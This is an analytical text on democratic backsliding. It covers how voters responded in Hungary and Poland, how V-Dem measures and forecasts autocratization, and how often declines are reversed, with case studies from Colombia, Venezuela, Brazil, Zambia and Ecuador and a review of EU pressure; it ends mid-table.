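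Gratton and Lee argue that voters may also accept attacks on checks when they fear a threat that only a strong leader seems able to handle. If the threat is great enough, voters knowingly trade liberty for security, and the leader does not need to censor anything. If it is moderate, the leader exaggerates it by controlling the news. El Salvador's voters, who credited Bukele with ending gang violence, fit the first case. Orbán tried something like the second with the war in Ukraine. The tactic probably helped him in 2022 but failed in 2026.

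### What voters did when they removed incumbents

The 2019 election rerun in Istanbul is the closest thing to a test of how voters react to a violation, because the same candidates faced the same electorate before and after the annulment. Grillo and colleagues report Svolik's comparison of the two rounds. The AKP lost ground mostly because some of its voters stayed home in disappointment and opposition supporters who had not voted the first time turned out. Voters switching from the AKP to the opposition mattered less.

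That result supports Svolik's model in that few partisans switched sides, but it also exposes a gap, because the model assumes that everyone votes. A violation that persuades hardly anyone to switch can still lead to an election defeat by changing who turns out.

Annulling an election result is an unusually visible violation. Hungary's court-packing, by contrast, was more than a decade old when Hungarians voted in April 2026, and the campaign was mostly about other issues. Péter Magyar, leader of the centre-right Tisza party, concentrated on the cost of living, economic stagnation, public services and corruption, according to bne IntelliNews' *Record turnout reported as Hungarians vote in pivotal election*.

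Hungary had no exit polls on election day, according to ThePrint, so the evidence on voters' motives comes from other surveys. Medián (2026), a Hungarian pollster, asked people shortly before the election why they had chosen their party. Seventeen percent wanted a change of government and 16 percent hoped for change, which Medián considers essentially the same answer. The other leading answers were livelihoods, nationwide corruption and peace, and none concerned courts or the constitution. The Centre for Eastern Studies, a Polish research institute, reported that 43 percent of Hungarians named prices and the cost of living among their main concerns, far above the EU average.

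After the vote, Medián asked why Fidesz had lost, and respondents most often cited corruption, according to Daily News Hungary's *Why Orbán lost*. This is weaker evidence of motive, because respondents were explaining other people's votes and the winner had talked about corruption throughout the campaign. It does suggest how attacks on checks can influence voters indirectly. Someone who has never heard of the State Audit Office may still resent the fortunes that friends of the government made while Fidesz's appointees ran the office. A complaint about corruption can therefore be about missing checks, though it can equally be about poor government.

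Poland's October 2023 election, which cost the governing Law and Justice party its majority, shows how hard it is to separate votes against attacks on checks from votes against policy. In 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal, most of whose judges the party had chosen, banned abortion in cases of severe fetal abnormality, and huge protests followed. Someone who voted against Law and Justice over abortion was objecting to both a policy and a captured court's ruling. A poll that lists "abortion" and "the rule of law" as separate answers would count that person under only one.

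The choice of challenger probably mattered as much in Hungary as voters' grievances. Ésik (2026), in *How Péter Magyar Defeated Viktor Orbán*, credits Magyar with winning over Orbán voters who were tired of corruption and poor results, and with taking his campaign to the countryside. Svolik's model shows why a violation loses the incumbent more votes when the challenger's policies are close to the incumbent's. If the challenger moves from 1 to 0.6 and the violation stays at 0.2, the incumbent holds only voters below 0.13, when the dividing line would have been 0.3 without the violation. In the evenly spread electorate, the violation now loses the incumbent 17 points, up from 10. In the polarised one, it loses them 22 instead of 5, if the other four-fifths of voters divide equally between the two ends and spread evenly there. The loss grows because the dividing line has moved into the incumbent's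 own camp, where many voters now see little policy difference between the candidates and can let the violation decide their vote.

The calculation leaves out any rival who might attract voters at the far end, and the 0.2 could stand for corruption as easily as for court-packing, since everyone dislikes both. It still helps to explain why Hungary's united opposition, whose parties ranged from well to the left to well to the right, lost in 2022, and why a former Fidesz insider won in 2026.

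Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) calls the result a landslide but questions how far voters rejected Orbán's model as well as his government. The surveys justify that doubt, because most of the grievances they record would have hurt any government after sixteen years in power, even one that had left the courts alone. Four years earlier, a majority had backed Fidesz when the same institutions were already captured.

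## How is backsliding measured, and can it be foreseen?

Researchers who compare countries have to decide whether a democracy has declined, but when the decline happens through small legal steps, they have no obvious event to count. Most of them rely on V-Dem, which surveys experts.

### From expert answers to an index

More than 4,200 academics and other specialists have answered V-Dem's questions about the countries they know. Most questions have a short scale of worded answers. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, taking the campaign, polling day and the aftermath together. A 0 means the official result had little to do with the will of the people, and a 4 means any errors were largely unintentional and made no real difference.

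Five to ten experts typically answer each question for each country and year, and they often disagree. Little and Meng's *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* reports that the experts' answers typically spread around the average by 20 to 25 percent of the scale, which is almost a full step. V-Dem corrects part of this with a statistical model that estimates how strict each expert is. If one expert keeps answering 2 where colleagues rating the same elections answer 3, the model treats that expert's 2 as roughly a 3. It then produces an estimate and an interval that probably contains the true value.

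V-Dem combines these estimates into indices from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index covers the right to vote, whether elected officials govern, clean elections, freedom of association and freedom of expression. The Liberal Democracy Index adds civil liberties and checks on the executive. Denmark ranks first on the Liberal Democracy Index with 0.88 and Sweden second with 0.85, but each score is uncertain by about 0.04 either way, so Sweden may well be more democratic.

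### When a decline counts as an episode

V-Dem uses the term "autocratizing" for any substantial decline in democracy, by whatever route. It sets a threshold because a small fall in a country's score, such as from 0.80 to 0.79, could be noise. According to Nord and colleagues, the Electoral Democracy Index must fall by more than 0.01 in a year, and such falls must total more than 0.1 within several years. The same rule in reverse identifies democratizing countries. Nord and colleagues also flag countries that have covered half the distance to the threshold ("near misses") or three-quarters of it (the Watchlist).

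Here is how the rule would treat an invented country that starts at 0.80:

| Year | Index | Fall that year | Total fall | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | | | Stable |
| 1 | 0.785 | 0.015 | 0.015 | Treated as noise |
| 2 | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.035 | Treated as noise |
| 3 | 0.74 | 0.025 | 0.060 | Near miss |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.030 | 0.090 | Watchlist |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.020 | 0.110 | Autocratizing since year 1 |

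V-Dem would recognise the decline only in the fifth year and then date its start to the first. Fidesz took less than three years to choose a majority of Hungary's constitutional judges. Some real delays have been longer. V-Dem now dates Croatia's decline from 2012 and Cambodia's from 2015, but neither country was on its list before the 2026 edition. Revised data and small changes to the method may explain part of the delay. V-Dem can also take years to recognise that a decline has ended. The Comoros left the list in 2026, although its decline had stopped in 2020.

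The high threshold keeps V-Dem from classifying a country as backsliding just because a few experts changed their minds, so some delay is acceptable. A more serious problem for detecting executive aggrandizement is that the rule uses the Electoral Democracy Index, which leaves out courts and parliament. A government that packed its constitutional court and did nothing else would lower its Liberal Democracy Index, but it would not start an episode until it also damaged the press, the opposition or elections. In the United States in 2025, for example, the liberal index fell by 0.18 and the electoral one by 0.10.

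### The 2026 counts

By this rule, 44 countries were autocratizing at the end of 2025 and 18 were democratizing. Twenty years earlier, 12 were autocratizing and 27 were democratizing. The most common change among the 44 was increased government censorship of the media, which occurred in 32 (73 percent). Repression of civil society had worsened in 30, up from 22 of 45 the year before.

The number of countries that are autocratizing has fallen from a record 50 in 2021, but this is weak evidence of recovery. Turkey and Russia left the list of autocratizing countries because their regimes had settled into stable autocracy, and Venezuela is not on it either.

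The world average on the Liberal Democracy Index depends on whether one counts countries or people. The average across countries peaked at 0.41 in 2012 and has since fallen 10 percent, to its 1995 level. The average weighted by population peaked at 0.39 in 2003 and has since fallen 30 percent, to its 1978 level.

India accounts for much of the gap. Its score has fallen by 0.31 since 2008, and it has about 18 percent of the world's people. Multiplying the two gives a fall of about 0.056 in the population-weighted average, nearly half of the total fall of 0.117. In the country average, India is one of 179 countries and accounts for a fall of less than 0.002.

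Nord and colleagues prefer to weight the average by population because democracy is rule by the people, and in their view gains in the Seychelles do not make up for losses in India. Four of V-Dem's five principal investigators disagree in a commentary in the same volume. They would weight every country equally, and they call some of the report's conclusions overstated. Between 2024 and 2025 the equally weighted average fell only from 0.374 to 0.372, and 175 of 179 countries had no statistically significant change.

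The population average is the right one for judging how many people have lost freedoms. The country average is better for judging how often governments dismantle checks, since each government is one case however many people it rules. But backsliding is gradual, so one year is too short a period to measure it. Over the ten years to 2025, 48 countries declined substantially on the Liberal Democracy Index and 15 improved.

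### Separating aggrandizement from other declines

Not all of the 44 countries are cases of executive aggrandizement. Soldiers took power in Burkina Faso and Niger, the emir suspended parliament in Kuwait, and Congress was the aggressor in Peru. Sixteen of the 44 were already autocracies when their decline began.

Laebens (2023), in *Beyond Democratic Backsliding*, a V-Dem users' working paper, tries to identify elected leaders who aggrandize their power, counting only those who weaken both horizontal and vertical constraints. She uses five V-Dem indicators of horizontal constraints, including purges of judges and parliament's investigations of the executive, and seven of vertical constraints, including harassment of journalists and the independence of the electoral authority. A country becomes a candidate if at least one indicator of each kind fell significantly within five years.

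The test produced 46 episodes for the years 1989 to 2019. Laebens dropped 13 because the country was an autocracy or the leader was the first elected after a transition. She checked the remaining 33 against Freedom House reports, the press and academic studies. She confirmed 23 and rejected 10 in which the fall had some other cause or none she could identify. Drawing on other scholars' studies, she added three leaders whom the indicators had missed: Álvaro Uribe in Colombia, Hipólito Mejía in the Dominican Republic and Andrej Babiš in Czechia. All three lost power before doing much damage.

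Laebens identifies 26 cases, a minority of which ended in autocracy. The indicators alone were wrong about three in ten of the episodes she examined closely, and they tend to miss leaders who tried to expand their power and failed. She requires that a leader weaken both kinds of constraint, which excludes some countries that V-Dem counts as autocratizing. The United Kingdom, for example, is on V-Dem's list largely because freedom of expression declined, which would not meet her test by itself.

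The principal investigators also separate two trends in the global data. Freedom of expression and association began to fall first, in countries that still hold elections, a decline they think executive aggrandizement describes well. More recently, fewer countries have been governed by elected officials, mainly because of coups in the Sahel and takeovers in Myanmar and Afghanistan.

### The dispute over expert judgment

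Little and Meng (2024) asked whether the global decline would still be visible without expert opinion. They looked at facts that require little judgment:

- Ruling parties and leaders have lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s.
- Winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen in recent years.
- The share of elections with real competition between parties has not declined.
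- Constitutional limits on executives have held steady or grown slightly, and leaders evade term limits no more often than before.
- More journalists have gone to prison since the early 2000s, but fewer have been killed for their work.

On these measures the world looks stable. Little and Meng offer two explanations for the difference from V-Dem's scores, and both could be true. Leaders may have moved to subtler methods that these measures do not capture, or V-Dem's experts may have become stricter, perhaps because of heavy news coverage of Hungary and Russia. V-Dem's model cannot rule out the second explanation, because it assumes that each expert's standards stay the same over time. It can identify one strict expert by comparison with colleagues, but if all the experts became stricter in the same years, the scores would fall just as they would in a real decline.

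*Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* (Gorokhovskaia 2024), by Freedom House's research director, disputes the suggestion that an American media echo chamber has influenced the organisation's analysts. At V-Dem, 61 percent of the experts were born in or live in the main country they rate. That weakens the argument that an American echo chamber influences its ratings, though experts anywhere can read the same alarming headlines.

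V-Dem's researchers replied that the amount of decline depends on how democracy is defined. Someone who counts only elections and turnover will see less decline than someone who also counts a free press and independent courts, which are hard to measure fully without expert judgment.

Laebens raises a problem that neither side can easily settle. Experts who have watched Hungary and Turkey may mark down a weakness in their own country that they used to overlook. But politicians have watched those countries too, and may now be more willing to exploit that weakness. A lower score could then reflect a real increase in danger even if no law had changed.

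*Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, a 2024 study, tries to bridge the two approaches by using observable facts to predict what the expert-based indices should be. It finds some backsliding, but later and less pronounced than some of the original indices suggest. The average level of democracy has either stayed the same or fallen modestly. Freedom House's scores fit the observable facts worst.

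Turnover is a flawed test for aggrandizement. Hugo Chávez, Viktor Orbán and, in 2024, Donald Trump each won power by defeating the governing party, so counting defeated incumbents makes the start of each episode look like a sign of democratic health. Little and Meng's strongest point is that if many leaders had successfully tilted elections, incumbents should by now be losing less often, but their data end in 2020 or 2021.

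Little and Meng also call it an extraordinary claim that major backsliding is occurring precisely in ways that escape objective measurement. For individual countries, the claim is ordinary. Hungary's nomination rules and state advertising, for example, would not appear in any of their measures, though anyone can look them up. As a claim about the whole world, it does need more evidence than expert scores provide. The careful reading is that the average country has declined modestly and a smaller number have declined a great deal. Little and Meng accept that Hungary and Venezuela are among the latter, and in *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* they note that everyone in the debate agrees backsliding is happening in at least some countries.

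### Why most alarms are false

A score describes the past, and V-Dem's principal investigators warn that people often extrapolate current trends too far. V-Dem's closest thing to a forecast is its Watchlist, which is based on how far a country has already fallen and so cannot warn of a sudden drop. Its recent record is mixed. Of the ten countries that joined the autocratizing list in 2026, four had been on the previous Watchlist (Madagascar, Slovakia, Slovenia and Togo) and two had been near misses (Croatia and Italy). The other four, including Kuwait and the United States, had been neither. At least three countries on the previous Watchlist, Cyprus, Namibia and Russia, still have not joined the autocratizing list.

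Statistical forecasting models try to do better by estimating the chance that a decline will begin in the next year or two. They look for patterns in past cases, using predictors such as recent changes in a country's scores, its income and how polarised its politics are. The difficulty is that new declines are rare. Suppose that one begins in 4 percent of country-years (one country observed for one year), and that a model detects 80 percent of them but also raises a false alarm in 10 percent of the years when nothing begins. In 1,000 country-years:

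| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A decline begins | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| No decline begins | 96 | 864 | 960 |
| Total | 128 | 872 | 1,000 |

Only 32 of the 128 alarms, or one in four, are right. The model is right in 896 of 1,000 cases, but a model that never raised an alarm would be right in 960. An accuracy of 90 percent is therefore weak evidence that a model forecasts well. Catching all 40 declines would raise the share of alarms that are right only to 29 percent, while halving the false alarms would raise it to 40 percent.

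Executive aggrandizement is rarer still. Laebens found 26 cases in 31 years, or roughly 1 percent of democratic country-years. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about one alarm in 13 would be correct.

Warnings that prove correct only a quarter of the time can still be useful, because they mean the risk is six times higher than usual. That is enough to justify sending election observers or asking the Venice Commission for an opinion on a bill, but hardly enough to justify sanctions. Some warnings may also look false because they led people to stop the decline.

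V-Dem's back-dating makes it difficult to test such a model fairly. Today's dataset records that Croatia's decline began in 2012, but nobody using V-Dem's list could have known that in 2013. A model tested on today's data therefore uses corrections that forecasters did not have at the time. Data for the most recent years still lack such corrections, so some countries that now look stable will turn out to have been declining.

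Event datasets record dated incidents, such as a law enlarging a court or a police raid on a newsroom, and can show a cluster of them within weeks. But these counts depend on reporting, so they can rise because journalists are paying more attention or fall because censorship is working.

Expert panels such as Bright Line Watch can also register a change within months, whereas V-Dem reports each March on the previous year. But Bright Line Watch relies on the same kind of judgment that Little and Meng question, and because it mostly rates one country, its ratings are of little use for identifying which others are at risk.

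### Signs that came early

The cases suggest some warnings that need no index, because they were visible in a bill or a dismissal letter.

| Country | When the leader or party gained power | Early step | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary | April 2010 | Government took control of nominations to the Constitutional Court | Three months |
| Venezuela | February 1999 | Constituent assembly declared a judicial emergency | Six months |
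| El Salvador | May 2021 (supermajority) | Parliament dismissed the constitutional judges and the attorney general | Same day |
| United States | January 2025 | President dismissed inspectors general | Days |
| Turkey | November 2002 | New penal code exposed journalists to prosecution | About two years |

In four of the five, an early target was a body that judges, prosecutes or audits the government. This fits Haggard and Kaufman's finding that leaders usually weaken horizontal constraints first. Nord and colleagues, however, call freedom of expression "often the first 'domino' to fall". The two claims conflict less than they seem to, because Nord and colleagues' counts show which freedoms decline in the most countries, not which decline first, and their list includes coups and existing autocracies. The principal investigators do find that expression and association began to fall before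 the other parts of the Electoral Democracy Index, but that index does not include courts.

Three kinds of step stand out in these cases. One is a change in who chooses judges, made before any judge has left. Another is the repeal of a rule that protects other rules from change, such as Hungary's four-fifths requirement or El Salvador's requirement that two successive parliaments approve an amendment. The third is passing major laws as private members' bills, as Fidesz did, which avoids the stage at which others could object.

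All of these cases come from countries where backsliding followed, so they cannot show how often the same steps are taken without it. Governments also change the rules on judges for ordinary reasons, and nobody has a good count of how many went no further. A single sign, like the model's alarm, therefore has an unknown and possibly high rate of false positives.

A warning is much more likely to be right if a second sign of a different kind also appears. Suppose a change to the courts and a change to the media each appear in 80 percent of declines and 10 percent of other years. If the two are independent, both appear in 64 percent of the 40 real declines, or about 26, and in 1 percent of the 960 other years, or about 10. Nearly three in four warnings based on both signs would then be right. Real signs are not independent, because a reforming government may change courts and broadcasting together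 with no bad intent, so the true figure lies between one in four and three in four.

Waiting for a second sign misses more declines and delays the warning. In Hungary the delay would have been about half a year, from the new nomination rule to the Media Act in late 2010, when most of the constitutional judges were still not Fidesz appointees. In El Salvador the legislative majority removed the constitutional judges and the attorney general in a single evening.

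## What stops it, and how often is it reversed?

A democracy that has begun to decline is more likely to become an autocracy than to survive, though many that break down become democratic again within a few years. Of the 44 countries that Nord and colleagues list as autocratizing in 2025, 28 were democracies when their decline began, and democracy has since broken down in 15 of those 28 (54 percent). That share probably understates the danger, because eight of the 13 survivors joined the list only in the last two editions and may decline further.

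Finished episodes give a better estimate. *U-turns – The Hope for Democratic Resilience* (2025), a V-Dem policy brief by Marina Nord and Staffan Lindberg, examines declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023. Of the 49 with a known outcome, 41 (84 percent) ended in democratic breakdown. Democracy returned fairly quickly after about half of those breakdowns. So out of every ten finished declines, one or two stopped short of autocracy, about four led to an autocracy that soon ended, and about four led to one that has lasted.

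### What counts as a U-turn

V-Dem calls it a U-turn when a country's democratic decline stops and renewed democratization follows within five years. The main study of U-turns, *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024; revised journal version 2025), counts 102 among 198 episodes of autocratization between 1900 and 2023, or 52 percent. Over the last thirty years the share is 73 percent. About 90 percent of all U-turns restored the earlier level of democracy or improved on it.

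These numbers look much more hopeful than the breakdown rate, mostly because of what the definition includes. Here are three invented countries with their scores on V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index. A score of 0.5 is a common dividing line between democracy and autocracy, and a rise must total more than 0.1 to count.

| Country | Before the decline | Lowest point | After the recovery | U-turn? | A democracy at the end? |
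|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.46 | Yes | No |
| C | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.30 | Yes | No, and it never was |

Cases like Country C are common. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) found that 36 of the 68 U-turns in an earlier version of the data began and ended in countries that were not democracies. Tunisia recently counted as a U-turn because its president held new elections after suspending parliament in 2021, even though most parties boycotted them.

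Country A shows why the 90 percent figure is less impressive than it looks. The smallest rise that counts as a recovery is nearly as large as the smallest fall that counts as a decline, so a country with a shallow decline has almost recovered by the time it qualifies. A country whose recovery soon ends never qualifies. The figure describes only recoveries that had already made some progress, so a government that has just defeated an autocrat can't use it to estimate its own chances.

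The long period also covers very different events. The Netherlands is on the list because German occupation ended in 1945, and Argentina because its military gave up power in the 1970s. Neither had to deal with judges whom an elected leader had lawfully appointed for twelve years.

### How long recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues studied whether recoveries endure in countries that had been democratic, become authoritarian and then returned to democracy. Their sample had 19 such turnarounds before 1994 and 21 after. They counted a turnaround as enduring if the country's score on the electoral index did not fall by more than 0.05 in the next five years. About 82 percent of the earlier turnarounds endured. Only two of the 21 later ones did, in Mali and Malawi, and both countries had stopped being democracies by the sixth year.

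The paper puts the failure rate at nearly 90 percent. Five of the 21 turnarounds ended in 2022, the last year of the data, so it was too early to know whether they would last. Excluding those five, two of 16 endured, a failure rate of 87.5 percent.

A bigger problem is that a fall of only 0.05 counts as failure. That is half the fall V-Dem requires before it classifies a country as autocratizing, and it is not much larger than the uncertainty in many scores. The fall is also measured from the end of the turnaround, the last year in which the score was still rising. That year is usually a peak, so a later fall is likely. Some of the countries that failed may have slipped only a little from their best year. Cheeseman told WBAA (2026), a public radio station, that nine out of ten U-turns "don't actually last", which makes the result sound more like collapse than the test supports.

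Still, most of the earlier turnarounds passed the same test, so its strictness alone cannot explain the drop. Bianchi and colleagues offer three explanations. Officials and laws from the authoritarian period obstruct the new government. The new leaders come to like the powers they inherited. And Western governments now put less money and diplomatic effort into supporting democracy abroad, while Russia and China are available as alternative partners.

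The two studies are compatible, since one measures how far democracy recovers and the other how long the recovery lasts. Neither provides much evidence about Poland or Brazil. Bianchi and colleagues use both countries as examples, but neither became an autocracy, so both fall outside their 21 cases.

A failed recovery can also be followed by a better one. Bianchi and colleagues cite Sri Lanka, where Maithripala Sirisena defeated President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 after promising to limit presidential power, then tried to make Rajapaksa prime minister in 2018. Rajapaksa's brother won the presidency in 2019, but mass protests drove him from office in 2022. Nord and colleagues now give Sri Lanka the highest democracy score in its history.

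### Zambia and Ecuador

Zambia became an electoral autocracy in 2013. In 2021 voters replaced President Edgar Lungu with Hakainde Hichilema, whom Lungu's government had once jailed on a treason charge. Hichilema's government decriminalised criticism of the president, and V-Dem classed the country as a democracy again by 2022. The reforms then stalled while the economy stayed weak. According to Bianchi and colleagues, the government reacted to public frustration by passing an intrusive cybercrime law and stopping opposition parties from organising. By 2025 V-Dem had moved Zambia back to electoral autocracy, though the classification is uncertain because the country is so close to the line. Zambia remains on V-Dem's list of ongoing U-turns because V-Dem doesn't count a democracy as broken down until it holds its first national election as an autocracy.

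Hichilema had a strong personal reason to dislike repression, but it made little difference. The laws that let Lungu act against opponents were useful to any president who expected to lose votes.

Ecuador's recovery began inside the ruling party. Rafael Correa, facing protests, agreed not to stand in 2017 and backed his former vice-president, Lenín Moreno, apparently expecting to return. Moreno broke with him, and the party's large majority split. In *Backsliding and Democratic Resilience*, Kaufman (2025) lists Ecuador as one of only four of the dozen countries he compares whose liberal democracy score had returned to its pre-decline level by 2024. Ecuador's score rose from 0.27 in 2017 to 0.45 in 2024, above its pre-decline level of 0.35.

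Nord and colleagues, with one more year of data, see a recovery in Ecuador that ended in 2022 and is now reversing. President Daniel Noboa, elected in 2023 and re-elected in 2025, has responded to a surge of gang violence with force, and Ecuador is on the Watchlist of countries close to autocratizing. Voters have restrained him, rejecting his proposal for a constituent assembly in November 2025. Correa had used such an assembly to get rid of Congress.

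The other three on Kaufman's list are Brazil, Moldova and the Dominican Republic. The stronger democracies have done worse than one might expect. Poland scored 0.62 in 2024, compared with 0.82 before its decline, and South Korea scored 0.63, compared with 0.79. When Trump returned to office, the United States had reversed none of the decline from his first term.

### Seats and judges

Few leaders get far in dismantling checks without a majority in parliament. Kaufman compares 22 countries that backslid with 13 where a populist leader whose commitment to the constitution was doubtful took office but did little lasting damage. The averages below come from his country scores, which rate judicial independence from 0 to 4.

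| | Became autocracies (12) | Backslid but stayed democracies (10) | Avoided backsliding (13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruling party held at least half the seats at its peak | 11 | 9 | 3 |
| Ruling party held more than 60 percent | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Judicial independence at the start | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Judicial independence at the end | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |

The last column differs from the other two in whether the leader's party has a majority. The size of that majority better distinguishes the countries that became autocracies from those that did not. Poland's Law and Justice party never held more than 51 percent of the lower house and lost the Senate in 2019, so it could damage the courts but could not rewrite the constitution as Fidesz did.

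The last row of the table is weak evidence about causes, because a fall in judicial independence is part of what backsliding means. Only the starting scores can help explain what came later, and they differ little between the groups. Kaufman also classifies India inconsistently, as a surviving democracy in this comparison and as an autocracy elsewhere in the same paper.

Even courts with poor scores have sometimes stopped a leader. In the Dominican Republic, judges tied to rivals within the ruling party blocked President Danilo Medina from seeking a third term. South Korea's Constitutional Court, which V-Dem rated at only 0.76, removed President Park Geun-hye in 2017 after members of her own party joined the opposition in voting to impeach her. In both cases the leader's party had already split, which made it safer for the judges to rule against the leader.

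Nord and Lindberg cite research finding that legislatures can do very little once autocratization has begun. This fits Kaufman's evidence better than it first appears to, because a parliament is a strong check while the leader lacks a majority there and a weak one once the leader wins one. Much of its effect therefore comes from preventing declines, which then don't appear in the data.

### Colombia and Venezuela

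The opposition's actions can also change the outcome. Álvaro Uribe, who became president of Colombia in 2002 and was popular for his campaign against guerrillas, tried to weaken the institutions that limited his power, as Hugo Chávez did in neighbouring Venezuela. The political scientist Laura Gamboa argues in *Resisting Backsliding* (2022) that Colombia's democracy survived partly because Uribe's opponents fought him in Congress, in the courts and at elections, while Chávez's opponents too often tried to remove him by other means.

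Uribe had changed the constitution once so that he could win a second term in 2006. His supporters then collected signatures for a referendum on a third, and Congress approved it in 2009. The opposition lacked the votes to defeat the bill but used procedure to delay it and to put breaches of the rules on record. On 26 February 2010 the Constitutional Court struck the law down, seven to two. The judges found that the signature campaign had broken the spending limits and that Congress had broken its own procedures. They also found that a third term would upset the separation of powers, because the constitution staggered the terms of other officials so that no single president could choose most of them. Uribe accepted the ruling and left office that August.

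Kaufman gives Congress more of the credit, and congressional resistance forced Uribe to shrink an earlier package of reforms. But Congress gave way on a third term, which the court then blocked. Opposition legislators helped by giving the court part of the basis for its ruling.

In Venezuela, some of Chávez's opponents backed the failed coup of April 2002. A general strike that began in December shut down much of the oil industry, and when it failed the government dismissed about 18,000 employees of the state oil company. In 2005 the main opposition parties boycotted the legislative election, and Chávez's coalition, which had held only a slim majority the year before, won every seat. Gamboa argues that each of these failures gave the government gains it could not easily have made on its own, and a reason to call its opponents enemies of democracy.

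Differences between the two countries weaken the comparison. Uribe's largest party never held more than 41 percent of the seats, and Colombia's courts began with a score of 3.56, compared with 2.33 for Venezuela's. By the time of the coup, Chávez had replaced Congress and appointed a new tribunal. Opponents may turn to coups and strikes because legal routes look closed, so the situation may have caused some of the harm that Gamboa attributes to their choices. The 2005 boycott is harder to excuse this way, because an opposition that could collect millions of signatures in 2004 could have won some seats.

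Abstaining can work when the rules let low turnout defeat a measure. In 2003 Uribe put fifteen questions to a referendum, and Colombian law required a quarter of registered voters to take part for a question to pass. His opponents urged abstention, and fourteen of the fifteen failed. In Venezuela, by contrast, the legislature filled its seats regardless of turnout.

Riedl, McCoy and colleagues reach a similar view from fifteen cases in *Pathways of Democratic Backsliding, Resistance, and (Partial) Recoveries*. A leader who works through a captured parliament still needs elections to justify the laws that parliament passes, so the opposition can usually still compete in elections unless it abandons them. Local elections can matter most, as in Budapest and Istanbul in 2019. They also suggest that an opposition may need new politicians, because such leaders justify their actions by pointing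 to the misdeeds of earlier governments.

### Brazil

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, had neither a majority nor a strong party. His party won about a tenth of the seats in 2018. Before the 2022 election he told voters, without evidence, that the electronic voting machines were open to fraud.

Judges on the Superior Electoral Court run Brazil's elections, so Jair Bolsonaro had no loyal commission to rely on. The court ordered platforms to take down false claims during the campaign and announced on the night of the vote that Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, a left-wing former president, had won with 50.9 percent. Nine parties had backed Lula, and he had chosen as his running mate Geraldo Alckmin, a centre-right politician he had once defeated for the presidency. Lula won by 1.8 points, so he could have lost the election without even a small part of that coalition.

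Bolsonaro's supporters stormed Congress, the Supreme Court and the presidential palace on 8 January 2023. That June the electoral court barred him from office for eight years for using his position to attack the voting system. In September 2025 the Supreme Court sentenced him to 27 years in prison for plotting a coup, and he began serving the sentence that November.

Brazil differs most clearly from the United States in how quickly it barred Bolsonaro from running. Its electoral court could bar a candidate without a criminal conviction, and it did so eight months after the election. American prosecutors did not charge Trump until 2023. Appeals and a Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity took up much of the next year, and neither federal case reached trial before he won again.

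Autocrats also bar politicians from running, as Venezuela did to María Corina Machado. In Brazil the same judge, Alexandre de Moraes, headed the electoral court in 2022 and later oversaw the coup case, in which prosecutors said the plotters had planned to kill him. His critics had reason to ask whether he could be impartial. But the case for the rulings is stronger, because the acts were public or well documented, several judges decided each case, and both Bolsonaro's ally and his opponents remained free to run.

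Scholars disagree about what the prosecution achieved. Kaufman thinks it weakened the coalition behind Bolsonaro and arguably eased tensions in Brazilian politics. Bianchi and colleagues think it worsened relations with the armed forces and did little to reduce polarisation. By Kaufman's figures, Brazil's liberal democracy score had returned to its 2014 level of 0.71 by 2024. In March 2026, Nord and colleagues expected that October's election would decide whether the recovery held.

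### When leaders defeat themselves

Opponents may get too much credit for stopping backsliding. Nord and Lindberg conclude from the paired comparisons by Williamson and colleagues that, where democracy survived, the leader had typically made a serious error, such as mismanaging the economy or tolerating corruption at the top. Park lost office over a corruption scandal, and Correa misjudged his successor. Corruption and the cost of living also counted against Orbán.

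However, leaders who stay in power often govern badly too. Under Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela had hyperinflation and millions of people emigrated, but he kept the presidency because he controlled the supreme tribunal and the electoral council. A leader's mistakes help the opposition only where an election, a court or a divided ruling party can still defeat the leader.

This is one reason time matters. Nord and Lindberg found that in successful recoveries, the decline had typically lasted four to six years, about one electoral cycle. With the possible exception of Bolivia, they knew of no democracy that had broken down and then returned to its old level after declining for more than ten years. Hungary will test that finding, because Orbán lost after sixteen years in power, eight years after V-Dem had stopped classing the country as a democracy. His defeat shows that voters can remove such a leader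 late, but returning to Hungary's 2009 democracy score is harder.

### What European pressure achieved

As members of the European Union, Hungary and Poland faced a form of outside pressure that Venezuela and El Salvador never did. The EU had three main tools.

Article 7 of the EU treaty lets member states suspend a government's voting rights. Four-fifths of them must first agree that there is a clear risk of a serious breach of the union's values, and then every state except the accused one must agree that a serious and persistent breach exists. The European Commission opened the procedure against Poland in December 2017, and the European Parliament opened it against Hungary in September 2018. The two governments promised to protect each other, which made the unanimous step impossible. Ministers held hearings for years but never voted on even the first step.

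Court cases did more, especially when courts acted fast. In 2018 Poland lowered the retirement age of its Supreme Court judges from 70 to 65, which threatened the jobs of 27 of the 72. That October, before ruling on the case, the Court of Justice of the EU ordered Poland to suspend the law, and the judges went back to work. The Polish case went better than that of Hungary's retired judges because the order came within months and because the court was by then willing to rule directly on judicial independence.

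The EU court had less success with a new chamber that could discipline Polish judges. Poland ignored an order to suspend it, and from October 2021 the court fined the country €1 million a day. In 2022 Poland replaced the chamber with another whose members the president selected. The fines had passed €500 million before they ended in 2023, and the Commission deducted them from its payments to Poland. Meanwhile, Poland's Constitutional Tribunal, which the government had packed, ruled that parts of the EU treaties conflicted with the Polish constitution.

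In Hungary, too, the effect of a ruling depended on its timing. The EU court ruled in October 2020 that a law aimed at the Central European University, founded by the financier George Soros, was illegal, but the university had already moved most of its teaching to Vienna.

Withholding money was the EU's strongest tool and the last one it used. For most of the 2010s, Orbán's government received large EU grants while it was dismantling checks, which probably helped it stay popular. In December 2022, member states suspended €6.3 billion under a new rule that protects the EU budget where the rule of law is failing. The suspension needed only a qualified majority, so Poland could not block it. Separate conditions held back much more money.

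| Tool | Poland, before the government changed in 2023 | Hungary, before the government changed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
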